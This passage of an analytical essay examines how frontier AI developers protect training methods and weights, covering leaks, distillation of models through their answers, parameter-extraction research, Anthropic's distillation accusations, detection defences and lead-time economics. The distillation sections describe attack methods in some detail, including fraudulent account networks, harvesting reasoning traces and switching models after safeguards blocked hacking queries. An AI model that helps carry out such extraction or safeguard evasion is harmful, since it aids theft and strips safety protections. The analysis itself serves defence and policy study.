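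Citations suggest slower diffusion. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the most common delay before firms cite other firms' research, which averages 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These figures don't contradict Mansfield's, because a firm may know about an idea long before it publishes work that builds on it. They suggest that ideas spread faster when their inventors publish them, although science and technology differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

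Neither study shows how long an AI company can keep a training method secret. Rivals can't take apart a model that runs on the developer's computers the way they can many other products, so a method might stay secret for longer than a year. But AI researchers share a large body of published work and often pursue similar ideas, which makes rediscovery more likely.

Staff who change jobs are an obvious way for training methods to leak. Cohen and Walsh (2000), in *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity*, used the Carnegie Mellon survey to compare 54 manufacturing industries. Secrecy was less effective in industries where recent hires were an important source of information about rivals' research. It also tended to be less effective where university research mattered more to industry. This is discouraging for AI companies because their field grew out of academic research.

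There appear to be no published figures on how many researchers move between frontier AI companies or how much they take with them. Prosecutors have accused some departing employees of taking files, but these cases reveal little about people who take only what they remember. A researcher may not know which parts of what they remember are secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend explaining this to people before they leave, which could prevent accidental leaks but not deliberate ones.

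Companies can control publication more easily than the other ways their methods get out, and they now publish less. The inventors of the transformer, the Chinchilla finding and reinforcement learning from human feedback all published their work, so rivals didn't need to steal it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how OpenAI released a long research paper with GPT-3 but left the architecture, size, training data and computing power out of its report on GPT-4. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, since withholding these details serves both.

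*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found a wider decline. The average score for how much AI companies disclose fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Anthropic lost only five. Companies were particularly secretive about training data and computing power. But the size of the fall is unreliable, because the scoring criteria changed between the two years and the 2025 average includes companies that were new to the index. The few cases where a company stopped disclosing something specific are better evidence. For example, AI21 Labs revealed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the most open companies.

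Developers that release their weights can still be secretive about their methods. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open models against 24 criteria about the main stage of training. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score dropped from 6 to 3 over several releases. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave each source's share of the training data, while later reports described the data only in broader terms.

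The decline is modest, and the scores don't cover closed frontier models. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, though both authors checked all of it. Still, the results show that a company can let anyone download its model while disclosing less about how to build the next one.

### What secrecy costs

Compartments slow research because good ideas often combine work from several areas. In the example, Dr. Chen gets a summary written by someone who may not know what she needs. If the summary leaves out something important, she has to start the process again. Two teams may also run the same failed experiment because neither can read the other's notes.

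There appears to be no measurement of how much this slows AI research, but a simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a rival learns all its methods from leaks, which take *d* months to reach it. If compartments reduce the developer's pace of research by a fraction *s* and lengthen the delay to *D* months, the developer's lead grows only if:

(1 − s) × D > d

If leaks normally take 12 months and compartments slow research by 20 percent, the compartments lengthen the developer's lead only if leaks then take more than 15 months. If a rival would make the same discoveries within 14 months anyway, the compartments shorten the lead. A developer can therefore weaken its commercial position by being too secretive, even if its secrecy works. For a method that would help people cause harm, however, a longer delay has value even if the developer falls behind.

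Secrecy can also slow an entire industry. Cohen and Walsh found that information from rivals suggested new research projects to firms less often in industries where secrecy was more effective. Industries where this was more common spent a larger share of their sales on research, after accounting for how well firms could protect their inventions. Rivals' ideas seem to have prompted extra research instead of replacing it.

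Cohen and Walsh also found that industries with better protection did more research, which complicates the argument for openness. For secrecy, that result depended on how they did the analysis, while the link between secrecy and reduced information flow was more consistent. Their data cover manufacturers in 1994. A company that gives a rival a good idea may not benefit from the research that follows, but it is wasteful for society if several AI companies each spend heavily to discover the same thing, or to learn that the same approach doesn't work.

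Secrecy about training also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's safety claims. If the training data included the questions in a safety test, the model may do well on the test without being safe in other situations. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Even among the 41 open models that Islam and Zaman examined, none met their criterion for disclosing this overlap.

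A company could reduce this drawback without publishing its methods by letting an independent evaluator inspect the training data under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing figures on overlap that reveal nothing about how it trains its models. Each evaluator would be one more person who knows something secret, but this is much less risky than publication. A company that refuses both options can't reasonably justify its refusal by the need to protect a training recipe.

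### Protecting only a few secrets

One reply to these objections is that a company could reserve levels 4 and 5 for a few insights that would save a rival years or make a dangerous capability much easier to build, and let people discuss the rest freely. Most researchers would then hardly notice the restrictions. RAND's framework allows this because it lets companies decide which insights to protect and how strictly.

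Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a company can rely on protecting a few "crown jewels". They found no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Some of the most important ideas, like the transformer, are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Many engineers may also need to know a method to use it, so a company that restricted it to a handful of people would struggle to put it into practice.

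This shows that the most valuable secrets can be hard to keep, but companies may still be able to identify them. A company may well know that a recipe that halves its training costs is worth more than a small improvement to its data cleaning. New ideas are harder to judge, because their value may become clear only after months of experiments, when dozens of people already know about them. The company also has to guess how soon someone else will have the same idea. Building a soundproof room to protect an insight isn't worthwhile if rivals will rediscover it in a few weeks, however much money it saves.

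## Copying a model through its answers

A developer that guards its weights and training methods perfectly still has to give customers the model's answers, which leaves it open to distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls that use legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but objects to competitors using distillation to acquire another company's capabilities. Most leading providers forbid this in their terms of use, according to Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026), though breaking those terms isn't necessarily illegal.

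### What the copier collects

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In the strict form of distillation, the student learns to match all of those probabilities. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's, training tries to make this sum as small as possible at each point in the text:

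−Σ p(w) × log q(w)

A customer normally sees only the token the teacher picked, so a copier can only minimise −log q(w) for that one token. Strict distillation is therefore impossible through a commercial service, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter. The copier has to make up for the missing information by collecting more answers. If the teacher gives a token a 10 percent chance, the copier would need roughly 900 answers to the same question to estimate that chance from samples alone to within about one percentage point. Copiers instead ask many different questions and hope the student learns a general way of solving them.

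The working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers is especially useful for training a student, because it shows the steps as well as the conclusion. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1, its own reasoning model, suggests how much this working can help. The company tried two ways of improving an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, raised its score on a mathematics competition to 47 percent. Training on worked solutions from R1 raised it to about 73 percent. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could read all its reasoning, so a company copying a rival's model should expect a smaller improvement.

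The teacher can help in other ways too. Anthropic says DeepSeek had its Claude models grade answers against a marking scheme, which can provide the reward signal for reinforcement learning. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, of using Claude to write training tasks and solutions and to filter Z.ai's training data.

All this is cheap compared with developing a frontier model. A copier that collected 151 million answers, the largest number in any of the accusations, would pay about $3.8 million, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per answer and a price of $25 per million tokens. Long programming sessions would cost more, because customers also pay for the text they send in. But copiers can cut costs by sharing subscriptions among many developers, and some use stolen cards or login details.

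The student model's size and earlier training limit what it can learn, and it learns most about the subjects the copier asked about. In an April 2026 memo, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused foreign companies of distilling on an industrial scale, but he claimed only that the resulting products appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", ASIS International reports. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than its rivals had collected, but it gives no figures.

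### Recovering the weights themselves

Some writers, including Uren (2026) in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also call distillation "model extraction". It is clearer to keep that term for recovering a model's parameters (the numbers in the weights file), which distillation doesn't do.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues extracted models hosted by Amazon and BigML that were much simpler than today's. Some were short formulas that returned a precise confidence score with each prediction, so each answer gave an equation with the model's parameters as unknowns. With enough equations, the researchers could solve for the parameters. They recovered Amazon-hosted models with fewer than 1,500 queries each, for a few cents. Withholding the confidence scores made extraction harder but didn't prevent it.

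A language model has too many parameters, in too many layers, for anyone to solve for them all this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered only the final layer of two small OpenAI models, for under $20. They also worked out the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted some of the detailed numerical information their services gave customers.

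These results show that a service can leak weights through its answers, and that providers can reduce the leak by returning less numerical detail. Distillation is harder to stop because it needs only ordinary text.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, unnamed sources alleged that the company had distilled OpenAI's o1 model, Quanta Magazine reports. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and disguised where their requests came from, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Just Security reports that Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models that month.

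Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. An exchange is one request and its answer. The daily averages in the table are each total divided by the number of days in the period.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not known | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Not known | Tool use, programming, computer vision |
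| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not known | Programming, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Programming |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning |
| Z.ai | 17 days, June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning, preparing training data |
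| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning |

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told lawmakers in June that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two Alibaba totals can't be added. In September Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a shell company that resold access to American models.

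The totals probably overstate how much text went into training. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's work. Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training, but the rest only served its customers. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over ten days in June were for cleaning data that Z.ai had already collected. DeepSeek's total rose about eightyfold between the two reports, but some of the increase could come from better detection.

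The accused companies have said little in coverage of these claims. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. Liu sought comment from all three companies that Anthropic accused in February but reported no replies. DeepSeek did answer the earlier allegation about R1. During peer review of its *Nature* paper, it told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its web data would have included some text written by AI.

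### What outsiders can check

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. This is the right kind of evidence, but only Anthropic and its partners can see the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and argues that their copying strengthens the case for the export controls it supports.

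Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the Senate there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were distilling American models (Toner, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

Some details in the agencies' advisory are questionable, though. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both. It lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, though OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download. The agencies also say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable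 or Mythos models, apparently a failed attempt by Z.ai. These problems are a reason to be wary of the advisory's details, but they don't undermine its general accusation.

Critics have also pointed out that American developers are accused of training on other people's work without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes. This is relevant to how much sympathy the developers deserve, but not to whether the campaigns took place.

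### How much distillation contributes

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' model development. But a company may make millions of requests because they are cheap, so the volume alone can't show how much its models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

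Comparing amounts of text is also inconclusive. At 1,000 tokens per answer, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 151 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the 15 trillion that Meta reported using to train Llama 3. But copiers mostly use the answers in later stages of training, where a small amount of good text can greatly change a model's behaviour.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that this data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek's experiment is evidence against this, at least for a model of 32 billion weights. The two sources of improvement are also hard to separate if the teacher wrote the problems or graded the attempts.

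Another approach is to look for traces of one model in another. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* tested whether models contradicted themselves about their identity, such as which company had made them, and compared how similar their answers were. It found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. This suggests that copying is common but not universal among Chinese developers. However, similar answers could also come from shared training data, including chatbot text posted online. The tests also predate the 2026 campaigns.

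Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would set copiers back temporarily and hurt independent AI companies more than large technology firms with plenty of their own data. The Zyphra author thinks Chinese developers could instead hire experts to write training examples, though this would be slower and much more expensive. Zyphra distils other models itself, so the author knows the practice well but has a reason to play down its harm. Copiers could also distil open-weight models. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* observes that the best of these are now strong enough to reduce the need for Claude or GPT.

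The savings from distillation probably matter most to companies with little computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that distillation saves followers substantial time and money, but it gives much weaker support to the agencies' claim that followers' progress depends on distillation.

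### Finding the copiers

The simplest defence is to limit how many questions each account can ask, but this works badly against someone with thousands of accounts. The Moonshot requests that Anthropic counted over ten days came through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. An ordinary office worker might send more, so a limit strict enough to stop this traffic would make the service useless to many paying customers. Alibaba's campaign was easier to spot at its peak, when more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each.

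Identity checks make new accounts more expensive to create. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most, and can demand proof of identity when an account looks suspicious. But checks put off some honest customers, and they do little to stop someone using a real customer's stolen login details.

Providers can also look for accounts that seem to belong to one operation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the agencies, including round-the-clock use and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts. A single request usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

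Even an accurate detector will flag many innocent customers if copiers are rare. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 950 copier accounts and 9,990 innocent ones. Combining evidence from many accounts should reduce the errors, but the provider would have to keep and examine more information about its customers' activity.

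Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. This regional restriction makes direct access harder, but it has also helped create a market in conversations with Claude, which copiers want. Anthropic gives up legitimate sales in China, and Chinese companies reach the model through resellers instead. Most of the accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers.

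A copier blocked by one provider's defences may move to another provider. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. The agencies recommend that providers share information, which would make switching harder but would also mean competitors telling each other about activity on their services.

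### Making the answers less useful

A developer can hide the teacher model's reasoning from everyone. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training. Copiers have tried to obtain the full reasoning anyway. In one test of over twelve thousand requests, most attempts failed, but an AI company based a larger campaign on the few that worked. Anthropic has since added further protections. Hiding the reasoning also means that honest customers can't fully check how the model reached its answer.

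The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers worse output, for example by varying the style of answers, showing less reasoning or quietly switching them to a weaker model. A copier would then waste time and train on poor data. But in the example above, more than nine in ten suspects would be innocent customers, who would unknowingly pay for a worse service. Copiers also test the quality of what they receive, according to NSA, CISA and FBI, so they may be more likely than innocent customers to notice the change. The tactic is easier to justify once a provider has confirmed who is behind an account.

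A developer can watermark its model's answers by making the model slightly favour certain word choices, in a pattern that readers won't notice but a statistical test can detect. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same pattern, which would give the developer evidence of copying. Watermarking doesn't stop anyone from training on the answers, though, and rewriting the text can weaken the pattern. The evidence may also be ambiguous if the student model learned from public web pages that contained watermarked answers.

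### The limit on secrecy

All these measures are limited because the developer sells the model's answers and can't withhold them from every buyer who might use them to copy the model. It also can't tell from one good question whether the buyer will use the answer for work or for training, since that happens later on the buyer's own computers.

A developer can limit its best model to a small group of vetted customers. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But a developer that restricts access loses sales, and a rival could win them by selling a slightly weaker model to the public. Even vetted customers may use other companies' software that records their conversations with the model.

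Distillation is still a less complete way of copying a model than stealing its weights.

| | Training on answers | Stealing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ability gained | Partial, and uneven across subjects | The same as the original |
| Work needed afterwards | Training a student model | Finding computing power to run the file |
| When a better model appears | Collect answers and train again | Steal the new file |
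| Safeguards trained into the model | Mostly lost | Included, but the thief can train them away |
| Filters on the developer's service | In force while collecting | Absent |
| Chances to notice | Every request reaches the developer | The break-in and the transfer |

A distiller has to start again with each new generation of the model, but can begin collecting answers almost at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Training the student takes longer, and the developer may improve its own model again in the meantime. A thief who had the weights could also use them as a teacher, with access to all the output probabilities, no limit on questions and no monitoring by the developer.

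To limit misuse, a developer that controls the service can refuse dangerous questions, which it can't do after someone steals the weights. Refusing keeps the answers out of a copier's training data, as Z.ai apparently found. But Anthropic says its research shows that a distilled model's better general reasoning can help with biological or hacking tasks even when the collected answers contain little about either. The company that trains the copy also decides which safeguards to add. Most criminals couldn't run a large distillation campaign, but they can download the copy if the company publishes its weights.

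## Lead time and the assets a thief does not get

A company that is first with a better product can profit from it even if every competitor knows how it works, because competitors need time to build their own. Until they do, the company is the only seller. It can use this head start to lower its costs, win customers and begin work on the next version. Levin and colleagues cite studies that found aircraft and semiconductor makers profited from innovation mainly through head starts and production experience.

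Stealing a model's weights can shorten the developer's head start, but it doesn't give the thief the computing power, staff and customers needed to build a business on the model.

### How long imitation took manufacturers

In the Yale survey, Levin and colleagues asked managers how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The table sorts 129 lines of business by their median answer.

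| Innovation | Under 6 months | 6–12 months | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | Over 5 years | Not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product, no patent | 18 | 67 | 39 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Major product, no patent | 3 | 22 | 89 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Major product, patented | 2 | 6 | 64 | 40 | 8 | 9 |
| Major process, no patent | 2 | 20 | 84 | 17 | 2 | 4 |

Competitors usually needed less than a year to copy an ordinary unpatented product, but one to three years to copy a major one. Mansfield's research found that they generally knew how a new product worked within about a year, so a firm with a major innovation often kept part of its head start after the secret was out. A developer whose weights are stolen does not keep that head start over the thief.

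Copying was also expensive. In 105 of 127 lines of business, duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research, but for a typical unpatented product, the cost was half or less in 67 of them. *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2008) gives a general figure of 40 to 60 percent.

Levin and colleagues found little relationship between managers' ratings of lead time and how long imitation took. Any correlation they found was below 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match. They suggest that a head start can be valuable even if copying is quick and cheap. This matters for AI developers because their head starts are much shorter than one to three years.

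### How far ahead AI developers are

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For each day since the start of the year, they found the most recent date when the world's leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the lag. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch analysis had found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

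This method favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the data. If Edwards and Emberson had required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

A lag in months is also hard to define because the leading score rises in jumps. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Kimi came out more than eight months after GPT-5, which it beat, and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which still scored higher. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both groups and compare those, although this can hide a sudden change.

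Edwards and Emberson think their four-month estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often keep their questions private by running Chinese open-weight models through other companies' servers, where the models may perform worse.

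The lag also varies with the task. On a test that uses photographs of half-built furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability separately. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. Most of its tests in 2025 had put the gap between open-weight and closed models at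 six to ten months.

The gap may have stopped narrowing. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applied Epoch's hacking index to a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not match that jump that summer. Aspen Digital reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models.

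More recent estimates of the lag in general ability vary. In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo as 177 days behind. About a week earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* had forecast that the lag could grow to nine months, because the US government was making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia and American developers were improving their defences against distillation.

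Closed developers catch up with each other much faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index changed 17 times after February 2024 and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year from March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These figures are for individual models, so in some of the changes a developer may have overtaken its own model.

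Each of these leads matters for a different purpose. A developer can charge high prices only while its closest competitor has nothing as good, which may be just weeks. The lag of open-weight models shows how soon customers will get a cheap alternative and how soon people with harmful aims can download a model with the same abilities. Governments worried about national advantage pay more attention to the gap between American and Chinese models, which has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14, according to Epoch AI.

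### What a theft costs when the lead is short

A simple model shows how the length of a lead affects what a developer loses from theft. Suppose a new model earns profit at a steady rate *r* per month until competitors catch up after *L* months, and that a theft would end this profit immediately. Let *h* be the monthly rate at which thefts occur, so that 0.05 means roughly a 5 percent chance each month. The probability that nobody has stolen the weights by month *t* is e^(−ht). Adding up the expected profit over the whole lead gives:

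expected profit = r × (1 − e^(−hL)) ÷ h

Without any risk of theft, the developer would earn r × L. The expected share it loses is therefore:

1 − (1 − e^(−hL)) ÷ (hL)

The table gives results for two levels of risk. The higher level is pessimistic because it implies a 45 percent chance of theft within a year.

| Length of lead | Profit lost at 1% a month | Profit lost at 5% a month | Loss at 5%, in months of profit |
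|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.8% | 4% | 0.06 |
| 4 months | 2% | 9% | 0.4 |
| 7 months | 3% | 16% | 1.1 |
| 12 months | 6% | 25% | 3.0 |
| 24 months | 11% | 42% | 10.0 |

A longer lead increases the loss because a thief has more time to succeed and a successful theft destroys more months of profit. For short leads, doubling the lead roughly quadruples the money at risk.

Secrecy is therefore worth more the longer the lead would otherwise last. Suppose better security cuts the monthly risk from 5 to 1 percent. This is worth about 0.3 months of profit with a four-month lead, which may not cover the cost of the security, and 7.4 months of profit with a 24-month lead. Mosel's model of independent invention similarly implies that a secret isn't worth much to its owner if competitors will soon discover it for themselves.

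If competitors are only four months behind, the profit from a single model gives its developer a fairly weak reason to protect the weights. The reason is stronger if the thief can use the weights to build something new, or can steal the next model too.

### Thieves who come back, and thieves who build

The calculation treats each model as a separate product, but developers release a series of them. Suppose a developer launches a new model every four months and so keeps a four-month lead for two years. If each theft is a separate event, the developer can expect to lose about 9 percent of its profit. But an intruder who stays hidden in the network could copy every new model on the day it is finished. The first break-in would then end the developer's lead for the rest of the two years, and the expected loss would rise to 42 percent, the same as for a single 24-month lead. A short lead therefore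 makes each stolen file less valuable but does little to reduce the risk of leaving an intruder undetected.

A rival could also use a stolen model to improve its own. It could study the design, continue the training, or train its own model on the stolen model's outputs without the limits that distillers face. If this saved the rival two months on its next model, the original developer's next lead would shrink from four months to two. The developer would lose half of its profit from that model, far more than the 9 percent in the table.

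Other omissions make the loss look too large. A thief needs time to put the weights to use, and profit doesn't fall to zero when somebody else has an equally good model. A competitor may have been about to catch up anyway. The loss estimate also assumes that the thief can take all of the developer's customers at once, which would be difficult for most thieves.

The calculation also ignores misuse, except where it costs the developer money.

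### EMI and the CAT scanner

The economist David Teece used the term complementary assets in 1986 to explain why innovators often lose to imitators. An innovation seldom earns money by itself, because a company also has to make it, sell it and support customers. If copying is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever is best equipped to do those things.

Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel illustrate this with the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture of the inside of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it in the 1960s as an engineer at EMI, a British company better known for owning the rights to the Beatles' records. EMI launched the scanner in 1972 and quickly led the world market, although it had little experience of making or selling medical equipment.

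EMI had expected demand to resemble that in Britain, where only a few regional hospitals bought such expensive machines. American hospitals compete by offering the latest equipment, so most wanted a scanner. EMI couldn't produce enough, and its new American factory had technical problems. GE Medical Systems, one of the first customers to buy a scanner, reverse-engineered the technology and found ways around EMI's patents. GE already had large factories, a sales network and maintenance staff, and soon led the market. EMI eventually gave up and sold its struggling medical business to GE.

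EMI's scanner combined well-known technologies, so it was easy to copy once people had seen it. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel think EMI would probably have done best to license it to GE. They summarise Teece's argument in a grid that distinguishes generic assets, which any company can buy or rent at a competitive price, from specialised assets, which are tied to the innovation and hard to obtain.

| | Generic assets | Specialised assets |
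|---|---|---|
| Easy to imitate | Customers get most of the value (simple toys) | Owners of the assets get most of it (CAT scanner) |
| Hard to imitate | Innovator gets most of it (chip designers that outsource production) | Innovator and owners of the assets share it (biotechnology) |

Frontier AI is hard to place in this grid. Competitors match a model's abilities within months, which puts frontier AI in the upper row. Computing power looks like a generic asset, since anyone with money can rent chips by the hour. If it is, customers should get most of the value through low prices. But computing power has become scarce. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. While that lasts, companies with large data centres should be able to keep more of the profit, as GE did.

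### What a stolen file doesn't include

A company that stole a model to compete with its developer would first need computing power. Holding a one-terabyte file in memory takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and serving customers takes many more. AISI's longest tests used 100 million tokens each, which cost about $85 at Anthropic's prices for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If 100,000 customers each used that much daily, the bill would be $8.5 million a day. Anthropic's price includes its profit margin, so running the model would cost the thief less, but the thief would still have to finance a large business.

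Money may not be enough to get the chips, either. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed new models because it had less access to advanced chips. According to Bloomberg, data centres in the region had spare capacity at the time, but new American rules limited what they could rent to Chinese companies. A company in that position might not be able to serve many customers even if it stole a frontier model.

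A thief also needs engineers to connect the model to other software, keep it running and fix its faults. The developer's staff know why they made each choice in training, which helps them improve the model, while the thief has only the result. A stolen model will fall behind quickly if the thief can't improve it. At the recent pace, even the best model in the world would probably lose first place after about seven weeks.

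Customers are harder still to steal. A business that has built its software around one provider needs a reason to switch, and it will want a new supplier that can answer questions about security and will still be in business next year. A thief can't openly explain where the model came from. The thief could sell it under another name, but the original developer could compare the two models' answers, and any large customer would be taking a legal risk.

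These obstacles wouldn't stop every company. GE was a threat to EMI because it already had everything except the scanner. A large technology company with its own data centres, engineers and customers would need little besides the weights. If its government also protected it from foreign lawsuits, the legal risk might not deter it either. Complementary assets therefore protect best against small or new competitors, which are also the least likely to take many customers.

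The profit calculation can allow for this. If a theft would take only a fraction *k* of the developer's remaining profit, the expected loss is *k* times the figure in the table. If the monthly risk of theft is 5 percent and a thief could take 30 percent of the remaining profit, the developer would expect to lose about 3 percent of its profit with a four-month lead and 13 percent with a 24-month lead.

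### Selling a model that anyone can download

Companies that publish their weights provide some evidence of how small *k* might be. Several of them, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, charge for access to models that customers could download for free and run themselves. Many customers would rather pay for access than rent chips and hire people to manage them.

These developers also compete with companies that host the same models. In Epoch's data, Fireworks runs versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Together runs a version of Z.ai's GLM-4.7. Neither host had to pay for the training. A developer in this position can charge little more than the cost of running the model unless it offers something extra, such as better service. This is what Teece's grid predicts when an innovation is easy to copy.

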